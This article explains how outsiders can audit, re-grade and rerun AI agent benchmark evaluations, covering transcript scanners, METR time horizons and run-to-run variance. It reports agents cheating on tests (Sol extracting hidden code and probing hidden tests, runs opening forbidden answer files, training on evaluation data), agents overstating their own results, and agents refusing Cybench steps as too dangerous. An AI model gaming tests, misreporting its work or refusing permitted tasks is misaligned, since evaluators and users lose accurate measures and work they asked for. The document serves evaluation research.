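Kirgis and colleagues' own case study concerns τ-Bench Airline, in which a model plays an airline's customer service agent. The model talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and must follow a policy document. The usual score, pass^5, estimates how often an agent would succeed at the same task in all five attempts. The team looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or where stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. They used these patterns to write criteria for judge models, which read each transcript alongside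 the official answer and, without knowing the original result, decided whether the agent deserved to pass. People checked each question afterwards.

The team found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the agents must have averaged about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. This is consistent with the tasks being unfair, but the agents might not score 40% on a repaired benchmark, because the repaired tasks could be harder than the 25 that remain.

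The transcripts also revealed a difference between agents that their scores did not show. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

Automated audits can find more faults when they have transcripts as well as tasks. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, which used an AI agent to assess 168 benchmarks and found more major faults when the agent also had transcripts. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) introduced another system, BenchGuard. Using one model, BenchGuard found 83.3% of the known faults in a science benchmark without transcripts and 91.7% with full transcripts. On a biology benchmark,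 where only summaries of the runs were available, one model's detection rate rose from 45.8% to 66.7% with the summaries, but other models gained nothing or did slightly worse. For anyone who wants outsiders to find faults, this is a reason to release full transcripts rather than summaries.

### Reviewing transcripts step by step

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts in full, so *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure in which people read a sample and software searches the rest. The team came from AISI, its US counterpart CAISI, METR and several other organisations. Their worked example starts with surprisingly low scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and uses Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI built with the software group Meridian Labs.

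Before analysing the logs, reviewers decide what they want to know, gather the transcripts, remove incomplete runs and put the rest in one format. They also need context, including the model's settings, tools, limits and instructions. Kirgis and colleagues stress that reviewers need the full instructions to judge whether a shortcut is cheating, and the outcome of each run to connect a behaviour to success.

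Reviewers then read some transcripts by hand to decide what to look for. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling both passes and failures, along with runs that hit a limit and successes that took suspiciously few steps. In the Cybench runs, agents were declining key steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. The team therefore narrowed its question from whether the evaluation had worked to whether agents were refusing, and defined four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an explicit refusal, and persistent refusal with no attempt at the task.

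The next step is to build a scanner, a program that labels every transcript. The team's first scanner searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but it missed refusals that were worded differently. They replaced it with a language model given the four definitions. The model read whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials it sometimes carried on with the hacking challenge instead of labelling the transcript, so the team rewrote its instructions to mark where the transcript began and ended. They also advise making a scanner cite the passage behind each label, since scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript.

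People then label a sample of transcripts without seeing the scanner's answers. The sample should include every category, passes and failures, and cases where the scanner was unsure. It must also include transcripts the scanner did not flag, or the scanner's misses will stay hidden. If the label is a matter of judgement, several people should assign it independently. Kirgis and colleagues add that these transcripts should differ from those used to refine the scanner, which may otherwise look more accurate than it is.

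The comparison gives two error measures. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that show the behaviour, and recall is the share of all transcripts with the behaviour that the scanner flags. Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts as refusals and people confirm 80 of them, so its precision is 80%. If people then read 90 of the 900 unflagged transcripts and find three refusals, the 900 probably contain about 30. That makes about 110 refusals in total, so recall is about 80 out of 110, or 73%. An estimate based on three cases is imprecise, so the release should also give a range.

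Which measure matters more depends on the purpose. If reviewers are looking for an agent that deletes a database, they can discard false alarms by hand, but a miss could be serious. If they want to estimate how much cheating inflated a score, false alarms and misses both distort the estimate. They also have to check whether the cheating happened in successful runs, because cheating in a failed run did not raise the score.

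The error rates apply only to the scanner the reviewers tested. Dubois and colleagues say a scanner needs validating again whenever its underlying model changes. The information the scanner receives can matter too, as *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports for automated auditors. That study's tool for fetching transcripts uses a fixed random seed so that repeated audits don't differ merely because the auditor drew different evidence.

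AISI's earlier study skipped some of these steps. Its staff ran model-based scans on a subset of transcripts and, for readability, treated the results as accurate. They list this as a limitation. The conclusion about B4 is still sound because it also rests on message counts and an exact phrase search. The claims about subtler behaviour, such as models gradually giving up, depend more on the scans.

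One objection to the method is that it uses one fallible model to check an evaluation of another. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task. Their reply is convincing for open refusals but less so for subtle cheating, where a reviewer may need to understand the task about as well as the agent did.

### When the audit itself is wrong

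An audit is also a measurement, and its code can contain faults. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the mistakes they made while auditing five safety benchmarks with two small open models. They used perturbation audits, which measure how scores change when test questions are edited. Rewording a question or changing its layout should affect the score little, while reversing its right answer should affect it a lot. The team divided the average change from answer-reversing edits by the average change from rewording or layout edits, whichever was larger. A high ratio appeared to show that a benchmark's scores depend on the meaning of its questions rather than their presentation.

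They describe five kinds of failure, each of which can produce a believable false result.

One edit changed the labels on the answer options, but the scoring code built its own prompt without the new labels. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and BBQ, which tests social bias, the edit changed none of the prompts the model saw. An auditor who saw the stable score would conclude that the benchmark is robust to layout changes. The team's check missed the problem because it covered a different piece of code, where the edit appeared to work on over 98% of items.

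On TruthfulQA, the program used to extract answers could read only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. Edits to the prompt's layout changed how the model phrased its answers, and so how many the program could read. The model would appear sensitive to layout even if its choice of answer had stayed the same.

The team's scoring of CrowS-Pairs departed from the benchmark's method. Each item presents two sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the team's code counted the stereotyped one as correct. A score of 0.99 therefore looked like excellent fairness when the model had nearly always chosen the stereotype. The model may not have preferred stereotypes, though, because the stereotyped sentence seems to have been listed first every time, and a habit of choosing the first option could produce the same score. Option order also caused a problem on TruthfulQA, where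 the code listed correct answers first and one early run got a perfect score.

A third scoring fault appeared on ToxiGen, where a model has to recognise toxic text. The scorer looked for the words for "toxic" and "non-toxic" among the model's 50 most likely next tokens. On most items it found neither, so it used a default answer. Surface edits then left the score unchanged, while edits that reversed the right answer still moved it by 0.2. With the team's minimum denominator of 0.01, the ratio would be 20, which would look like a superb result even though most of the scored answers were defaults. The team had introduced this bug while repairing the edits that did nothing.

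Analysts often estimate uncertainty by drawing many random samples from their results and seeing how much the answer varies. When they compare original questions with edited versions, each original has to be sampled together with its edited version. Otherwise, differences in difficulty between questions get mixed in with the effect of the edit. The error bars then usually come out too wide, and a real effect can look like chance. Li and colleagues have the weakest evidence for this failure, since they never ran both sampling methods on the same data.

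**The team's ratio doesn't suit BBQ.** The edit in BBQ swaps one demographic group for another, and a fair model should not change its answer. The ratio rewards change, so fair behaviour scores low. One model's score stayed the same when the groups were swapped, which could mean that the benchmark is broken or that the model is perfectly fair. The model may also have been unable to do the task, since it scored 0.34 on questions with three options, barely above chance.

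Li and colleagues argue that readers cannot detect these failures from the reported numbers. That is true of most of them, but a perfect score or a change of exactly zero should make a reader suspicious. A good engineer could catch the ineffective edits, the unreadable answers and the faulty error bars by reviewing the code. Catching the scoring faults and the unsuitable measure also requires knowing what the benchmark is supposed to test.

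Li and colleagues propose six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six, but none could have, because two of the checks were still only proposals. The result is therefore not evidence about whether the five benchmarks are valid. One team's experience with two models also can't show how common these failures are, and the team tested only perturbation audits.

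Their most practical proposal is that auditors publish a history of their mistakes. Each entry would record the original wrong number, how someone noticed it, which results it affected, how much the repair changed them, and whether the auditors had introduced the fault during an earlier repair. A similar history would help readers judge the coding audits. To check the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, an outsider needs the reviewers' verdict on each of the 138 problems, including the cases where the second team overruled the first.

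## Recomputing a score from saved records

If the testers published the right files, an outsider can redo the last steps of the evaluation from the saved runs and check the score without running the model again. This works even after the company has withdrawn the model.

To recompute a headline score, an outsider needs the individual scores, any weights, and the rules for excluding runs. They can then catch arithmetic mistakes and missing tasks, and see how the headline score would change under a different rule. Some testing software makes this easy. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, saves logs of its evaluations, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.analysis* documents a function that reads a folder of these logs into a table. By default, the function stops at the first error. A user can switch that off and get a list of errors along with the table, but should then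 check the list, because a missing run changes the total.

To re-grade saved outputs, an outsider also needs everything the grader used, including any hidden tests, reference answers, or final state of a database or folder. They can then find faults in the grader or show that another reasonable grader would have graded the outputs differently.

Neither exercise can establish that the records are complete. If a release describes eight attempts at each of 25 tasks, a reader can check that there are 200 transcripts, but the count would be the same if the testers had made 300 attempts and kept the best 200. The records also can't prove which model produced them, because a transcript contains only the name that the harness recorded. Epoch AI's comparison of hosting companies showed how much a model served under the same name can differ from one company to another. Evidence on both points has to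 come from elsewhere, such as a rerun or the usage records of the company that served the model.

### Fifteen forbidden shortcuts

Suppose a model passes 120 of those 200 attempts. Reviewers then find that in 15 of the passes it took a shortcut the instructions forbade, such as opening the answer file. The score depends on how the testers handle those 15 runs.

| Treatment of the 15 runs | Calculation | Score |
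|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 120 of 200 | 60% |
| Count them as failures | 105 of 200 | 52.5% |
| Discard them | 105 of 185 | 56.8% |

All three scores are arithmetically correct. The 60% score is how often the model got past the grader, and 52.5% is how often it did the task as instructed. The 56.8% score is harder to interpret, because discarding the runs where the model cheated assumes that it would otherwise have passed them about as often as it passed the remaining runs. If it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do, 56.8% is too high.

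A reader who has only the headline score cannot calculate the others from it. A file of passes and failures would let them confirm only the 60%. If the file also labels the 15 runs, they can calculate all three scores, and with the transcripts they can decide whether the labels are right. For example, a reader who thinks five of the shortcuts were legitimate would raise the 52.5% score to 55%.

The labels should also cover failed attempts to cheat. Suppose the model tried to cheat in another ten runs and didn't pass. If the testers discard every run with an attempt to cheat, 105 passes remain out of 175 runs, and the score is 60% again. The testers could therefore report 60% either by counting passes gained by cheating or by discarding every run in which the model tried to cheat.

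### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026) had to choose how to score cheating attempts when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. Sol's horizon is about 11.3 hours if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard method, 71 hours if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

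METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness, though it believes the prompts and task wording can affect the rate.

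The invented scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, while METR's largest figure is more than 20 times its smallest. A time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve of success rates crosses 50%, and METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so both 71 and 270 hours are extrapolations. Only a few long tasks determine the far end of the curve. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of those tasks, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. Even the standard method gave an interval of 5 to 40 hours.

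METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. Publishing all three figures was still much more useful than publishing 11.3 hours alone, because readers can see that the result depends mostly on how cheating is treated. But a reader who wants to calculate a fourth figure, for example one that doesn't count borderline cases as cheating, needs to know which runs METR flagged and how long those tasks were.

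### A 20% drop without a new run

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model without rerunning any AI models. The correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. METR (2026) explained the change later that month in a note on its modelling assumptions.

For each AI model, METR fits a curve that gives the probability *p* of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

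*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 80% time horizon is a quarter of *h* when *β* is 1, and a sixteenth when *β* is 0.5. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that a large group of similar tasks doesn't dominate the fit.

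Until March, the fitting procedure also included a penalty on large values of *β* (regularization), which made every curve slightly too flat. This mistake inflated the results of the strongest models and depressed those of the weakest. Suppose a strong model passes 90% of one-hour tasks, and its curve has to go through that point. Its horizon, where the curve crosses 50%, is 9 hours with *β* at 1, but about 11.5 hours if the penalty pushes *β* down to 0.9. For a weak model that passes only 10% of one-hour tasks, the same change lowers the horizon from about 6.7 minutes to 5.2.

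METR's note also refits the saved results in other ways, focusing on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. In one test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve, and without them it became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

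Leaving out the public tasks had a larger effect. The horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5–10%. Almost all the difference came from the five tasks in RE-Bench, a set of public research-engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks for contamination found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

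Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR tested each curve by leaving out a family of tasks and predicting the results on it. The version that used one slope for all models predicted best, which is a decent reason to prefer it to the published method. METR points out that reasonable choices generally give results within its published confidence intervals, but those intervals are very wide.

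Refitting cannot correct errors in the task lengths used as inputs. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts by people fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When METR (2026) introduced the current version of the suite in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Capping every task at eight hours lowers recent horizons by 10–15%. A reader can try such caps, but learning the true lengths would require more timed attempts by more people.

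Saved runs also can't show how a model would perform on new tasks. The March correction needed no access to any model, but the January version added 73 tasks and removed 15, which required fresh runs. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

### What outsiders can redo with METR's files

METR publishes enough for others to check much of this work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, links to code that reproduces its figures. In January, METR added data for both versions of the suite to the same public repository. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, links to analysis code and raw data. Outsiders use these files. One of the alternative curves in the March note came from Gus Hamilton, who had looked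 into fitting it to METR's data. The independent website *Autonomy frontier tracker* uses a METR file with a record for each run and notes that METR's summary figures can appear before the run-level data.

With run-level scores, task lengths and the code, a reader can recompute a time horizon and test a different curve. Re-grading the runs is harder, because about 85% of the tasks are private and the results page has no mention of transcripts. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, then several people review the flagged runs and agree on any score changes. Outsiders have to trust those decisions. To undo one, they would need the run's original score and the reason for the change, as well as the final score.

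Readers would most want these labels for Sol, but in early September 2026 the results page had no entry for it and had last been updated on 8 May. The missing entry is consistent with METR's policy of publishing a time horizon there only if it can stand behind the estimate, since METR had doubts about all three figures. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, but says it can freely publish the parts of the evaluation that depended only on information that is now public. Those parts might include the run scores but probably not the raw reasoning that OpenAI let it read.

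### What three other releases include

Three papers from 2026 show how much the published records can vary.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents can reproduce the main results of 100 machine-learning papers. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji et al., 2026) used 119 previously logged runs from three other benchmarks to score how well agents handle evidence during research. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2026) compared how four safety benchmarks rank twelve models and found no evidence that the rankings agreed.

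| Release | Records published | What a reader can redo |
|---|---|---|
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Files and transcripts from the runs, frozen grading rubric, code | Totals and grading |
| Shi and colleagues | Converted run records, every request to the judge and every reply, scores, code | Totals, an exact replay of the grading, and fresh grading |
| Li, Fung and colleagues | Compact summaries, an imported score table, code | Totals and rank comparisons |

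*RECLAIM* uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. The judge reads the transcript and saved files of each run, traces the reported number to the experiment that produced it, and gives a score from 0 to 10. If the evidence is unclear, it writes a script to recompute the result from the saved outputs, but it never repeats the agent's experiment. Salunkhe and colleagues say that others can reproduce this grading but not the agent runs, since an agent would not take the same steps twice.

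The saved files matter because the agents' own reports are unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successful reproductions, but the judge confirmed ten of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19, and the judge confirmed 27. Re-grading only the final reports would produce a badly wrong ranking.

A reader can also change the pass mark, which *RECLAIM* sets at 8. On papers that came without a trained model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored at least 8 in nine of 33 runs and at least 6 in 22. Its success rate is 27% with a pass mark of 8, or 67% with a pass mark of 6, which counts partial results as successes.

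Three people also split the 396 runs that started between them and graded each one without seeing the judge's scores. Compared with their grades, the judge's verdicts on which runs succeeded had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.82. The judge passed 73 runs. If the people also passed 73, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that they and the judge agreed on about 60 of them, and that each passed about 13 that the other rejected. Because only one person graded each run, it is hard to say who was right about the disagreements, but readers have the transcripts and can decide for themselves.

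*Open-Endedness Bench* re-grades old logs using new questions; Shi and colleagues ran no agents. Their judge picks out what the agent claimed and did, and code discards any quotation that doesn't match the record word for word. For questions that need judgement, the judge answers three times and the majority answer is used. Since the release includes the judge's replies, a reader can rerun the code on them without calling the judge again. A matching result confirms how the code turned the replies into scores, but not whether the replies were correct.

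The saved records also limited what the project could detect. For 90 of the runs, Shi and colleagues could compare their results with rulings by the original benchmark's auditors, who had looked for agents that trained on test questions or used a disallowed model. Their method flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the auditors had found cheating. It missed the other because the script that prepared the training data was missing from the record, so no judge could have found the cheating there.

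The published counts also imply that the method flagged 13 runs that the auditors had not ruled against. These may not be false alarms, because the method also looks for other offences, such as repeating a run with different random seeds and keeping the best score. Reviewers following different rules can label the same runs differently, so a release should publish the rules with the labels.

An incomplete record can also make a model look worse than it is. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 out of 1 for its use of experiments, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.51. Shi and colleagues warn that a model scores low on this measure if its record omits its reasoning, and that they can't tell whether the model skipped the reasoning or just didn't write it down. Re-grading the same incomplete record would repeat any resulting error.

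### What 700 MB of missing logs would have shown

Li, Fung and colleagues did not release their full logs, which total about 700 MB, but they did release summaries containing the fields used for their main table and statistics. Readers can use these summaries to check the calculations and vary some of them. For example, only five of the twelve models completed the fifth set of tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses hidden malicious instructions. The analysis code treats the five sets separately, so a reader should be able to recompute the comparison on the four sets that most models finished.

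AgentHarm tests whether a model will carry out harmful requests. GPT-5.4 judged every model's responses, including its own, and tied for the safest score. Li, Fung and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured itself, and the summaries aren't enough to check. Someone with the logs could give the same 550 responses, 50 from each of the eleven models that completed the test, to a different judge and see whether GPT-5.4 still tied for safest. Anyone else would have to run the models again, which would produce different responses.

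For another benchmark, ODCV-Bench, the study imported a table of each run's median severity score from a panel of judge models. A reader can change the severity at which a run counts as misaligned, but can't tell from the medians how much the judges disagreed about each run.

### Re-grading with a different judge

Even with complete transcripts, a reader may no longer be able to use the original judge, because its developer has withdrawn it or changed the model behind its name. Suppose a reader re-grades the 200 invented runs with a new judge, which finds 25 forbidden shortcuts among the passes instead of 15. The strict score falls from 52.5% to 47.5%. The original judge may have missed ten shortcuts, or the new one may have raised ten false alarms, and the reader can't tell which from the totals.

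Shi and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge affects scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median difference between two scores for the same record was 0.04 with the same judge and 0.08 with another judge model. These medians are small, but individual scores can change much more. Their cheating score is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the number of offences, so finding one offence in an otherwise clean run cuts the run's score from 1 to 0.5.

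Saved replies are more useful here than saved scores because they contain the judge's original verdict on each run and the passage it relied on, so a reader can go straight to the ten disputed runs and read them. Replies to the exact original prompts also preserve the old grading after the judge is no longer available, although they can't show how it would have graded a new transcript.

If the replacement judge has to grade new runs too, it needs to be validated first, like any scanner whose underlying model has changed. A reader could measure the new judge's agreement with *RECLAIM*'s 396 human grades and compare it with the original judge's 0.82. The new judge should then grade every old run, including those nobody disputes, because if a table mixes two judges' scores, one model can look better only because the more lenient judge graded it. Testers can avoid much of this trouble by choosing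 a judge whose weights are public and keeping a copy, along with the software and settings they used to run it.

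## Running an evaluation again

A rerun tests whether someone else can get a similar score from the same model. This gives evidence on whether the original testers kept only their best runs and whether the model they name produced the transcripts, neither of which saved records can show. The scores will rarely match exactly, so whoever does the rerun needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce. A much larger difference suggests that the set-up changed or that the original testers selected their runs.

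### How far apart two runs should be

Suppose a test has *n* tasks, and the model solves task *i* with probability *p_i* each time it tries. If the tasks succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation of one run's score is

√(Σ *p_i*(1 − *p_i*)) / *n*

A task adds nothing to the sum if the model always or never solves it, and adds the most, 0.25, if the model solves it half the time.

If a model always solves 300 of a test's 500 tasks, never solves 100, and solves each of the other 100 half the time, it solves 350 on average, or 70%. Only the results on the last 100 tasks vary between runs. Each of those tasks adds 0.25 to the variance, for a total of 25, so the standard deviation is the square root of 25, which is 5 tasks or 1.0 percentage point.

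The usual binomial formula needs only the total score. It gives √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 points, because it also includes the variation from which tasks were chosen for the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data variance, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction variance, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. In the example, the variance per task is 0.21, of which 0.16 is data variance and 0.05 is prediction variance. A rerun uses the same tasks, so only the prediction variance contributes to the difference between runs.

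Suppose the first run scores 70% and the rerun scores 66%. The gap between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run, or 1.41 points here, so a 4-point gap is 2.8 standard deviations. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 200 reruns, which suggests that the set-up changed. The same gap is only 1.4 standard deviations under the binomial formula, so it would look like noise.

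The binomial figure is still better for claims about tasks outside the test. In one of Wang's examples, one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. Neither ever changes an answer, so every rerun would give the same scores. But another 100 questions could easily reverse the order, so the second model isn't reliably better.

The values of *p_i* aren't known in advance, and a single pass or fail per task isn't enough to estimate them. But two runs are enough to roughly estimate the standard deviation of the gap between their scores. If nothing has changed, the runs will disagree on a task with probability 2*p_i*(1 − *p_i*), so the standard deviation is about √*D* / *n*, where *D* is the number of tasks on which they disagree. In the example, *D* would be about 50. A 4-point drop could then mean that 35 tasks went from pass to fail and 15 from fail to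 pass. That is a net change of 20 tasks with a standard deviation of 7.1 tasks, so the drop is again 2.8 standard deviations.

This calculation needs the result of every task in both runs. If a release gives only the total, the outsider has to run the test at least twice to learn how much the total varies. Matching results by question also helps when comparing models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers cuts the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

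The formula underestimates how much scores vary when tasks succeed or fail together, for example when an outage ruins 30 tasks at once.

### The same model, asked again

The temperature setting controls how random a model's choice of each token is. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between runs. They tested three openly available models in two harnesses at two temperatures, running all 500 problems ten times under each of the twelve combinations. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs with the same setup ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

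Some of these standard deviations are well below the binomial figure. Devstral-2, a coding model, averaged 63.5% in one harness with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, compared with 2.15 from the binomial formula. But Qwen3-32B averaged 22.3% in the other harness with a standard deviation of 1.8, almost the same as the binomial 1.86. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so testers shouldn't assume that their own test varies as little as the invented one.

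Small differences early in a run can decide the outcome. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. Its first 93 tokens were the same both times, but it then phrased its plan slightly differently. In one run it searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and solved the problem.

Both runs used a temperature of 0, at which the model should always choose the most likely token. Runs diverged later at this setting, but their scores were no steadier. The setting also changed what the test measured, since the average score for DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness.

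To compare two systems, testers can estimate how many runs each system needs as 16*s*²/*d*², where *s* is the standard deviation of scores across runs and *d* is the difference they want to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If *s* is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs of each system, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

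A team that tests agents on a single task of its own gets noisier results because it can't average over hundreds of tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. The researchers scored each finished program on a million flights the agents never saw, using AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one.

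Three agents each ran on two models, 52 times per pairing. Results within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the best and worst pairings' averages. If a team compared two agents on the same model with three runs each, the weaker one would win 28–44% of the time. Switching to a larger model raised the average by 0.0091, but the larger model would still do worse in 28% of comparisons with one run each.

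Almost none of this variation came from the scoring. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained finished programs, the scores changed by no more than about 0.0002. The results also show why a rerun is a useful check on testers who may have published their best attempt. Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on the file meant for evaluation.

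### Rounding errors and busy servers

Runs at a temperature of 0 differ partly because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and the order depends on the chips and on the batch size, meaning how many requests they process together. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can change an answer. In one run, the model gave "know" a 49.75% probability of being the next word and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model chose it, and the two answers diverged from there.

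Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at a temperature of 0 under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME'24 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 combinations. The competition has only 30 problems, and deciding each one by a coin toss would give a similar standard deviation of 9.1 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit numbers, it was zero on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on MATH500.

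The two models in the study that wrote out long reasoning varied most on AIME'24, because a longer answer gives rounding errors more chances to change the result. The other two had standard deviations below 2 points even in BF16. All four are small models from 2025 or earlier, so these figures may not apply to the largest current models.

Someone who uses a model through a company's interface can't choose the batch size. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which argues that hosted models give varying answers at a temperature of 0 mainly because the batch size changes with the number of requests on the server. A rerun at a busier hour can therefore give different answers even if the model and settings are identical. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy at a temperature of 0 fluctuated by double-digit percentages between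 repeated runs.

There are two technical remedies. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes software that gives identical outputs whatever the batch size. Yuan and colleagues built a tool that stores the model in 16-bit numbers but calculates in 32-bit ones. Both require control of the server, so evaluators without it have to repeat the test and average the results.

### Renamed models, missing files and changed websites

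Companies offer dated model versions such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 so that a rerun doesn't test a newer model under the same name. OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect a dated version's outputs, but Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues say that this promise still needs evidence (*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, 2025).

Angermeir and colleagues found that missing or unusable files often prevented a rerun before the model version could matter. They began with 85 articles about language models from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 35 came without code or data, and the files for another 15 were too incomplete to recover. The researchers concentrated on studies that used OpenAI models and found 18 whose files looked complete enough to try. Only five were complete and executable.

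They ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, or until they had spent $500, and checked whether the published results fell within the middle 95% of their own. None passed on every result, but two passed on most.

The misses varied widely in size, so the gap between the published and rerun scores matters as well as the verdict. One study had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other languages, while the reruns averaged between 46% and 55%. In another study, of a tool that sorts computer log messages, 25 of 32 results passed. One of the misses was a published score of 0.881, against reruns of about 0.90. Those reruns barely varied, so even a trivial difference counted as a failure.

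Changes in the models may explain some of the large gaps. The translation study did not specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues used the one from June 2023. They also had to build the software environment for all five programming languages themselves, which could account for part of the 28-point drop. In another study, a prompting method beat the baseline on Python and PHP, but it lost in the reruns. Angermeir and colleagues suspect that a newer version of GPT-3.5 caused the reversal, as the original article had not specified the version either. To isolate the effect, someone would have to run the same code on both versions, but companies often withdraw the older one. Five of the 18 studies depended on models that were no longer available.

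Testers can at least check for an unannounced change during their own runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared the first and second halves of their runs on the larger model and found the same average to four decimal places. That makes a change partway through unlikely, but they can't rule out a change on the server between their two sets of runs.

Ordinary software caused as much trouble as the models. Six of the 18 studies had problems with the versions of the libraries they needed. Installing older versions sometimes helped, but in other cases the libraries conflicted. Half of the studies that had earned an official badge for reusable files failed its requirements a year later.

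This doesn't mean that 80 of the 85 articles are wrong. Angermeir and colleagues excluded studies that used other companies' models and chose not to ask the original researchers for help. The articles also use models from 2024 or earlier, but the same missing version numbers and files would just as easily prevent someone from rerunning an evaluation of a newer model.

If an agent can use the web, changes to websites can also spoil a rerun. The Terminal-Bench team, which runs a test of how well agents use a computer's command line, removed two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions had become public. Epoch AI warns that an agent may find the original dataset online, so testers have to keep updating their list of blocked sites. Testers can instead give the agent saved copies of pages, though this makes the test somewhat less realistic.

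### A different harness

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the same set of ARC-AGI-3 games in two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. An outsider who read about the 99.9% and reran the test in the Standard harness would probably get about 63%, even if everything else worked perfectly. The outsider would have tested a different system, so the lower score would not be a failed replication. More runs wouldn't close the gap, because the harness changes the average score rather than the variation around it.

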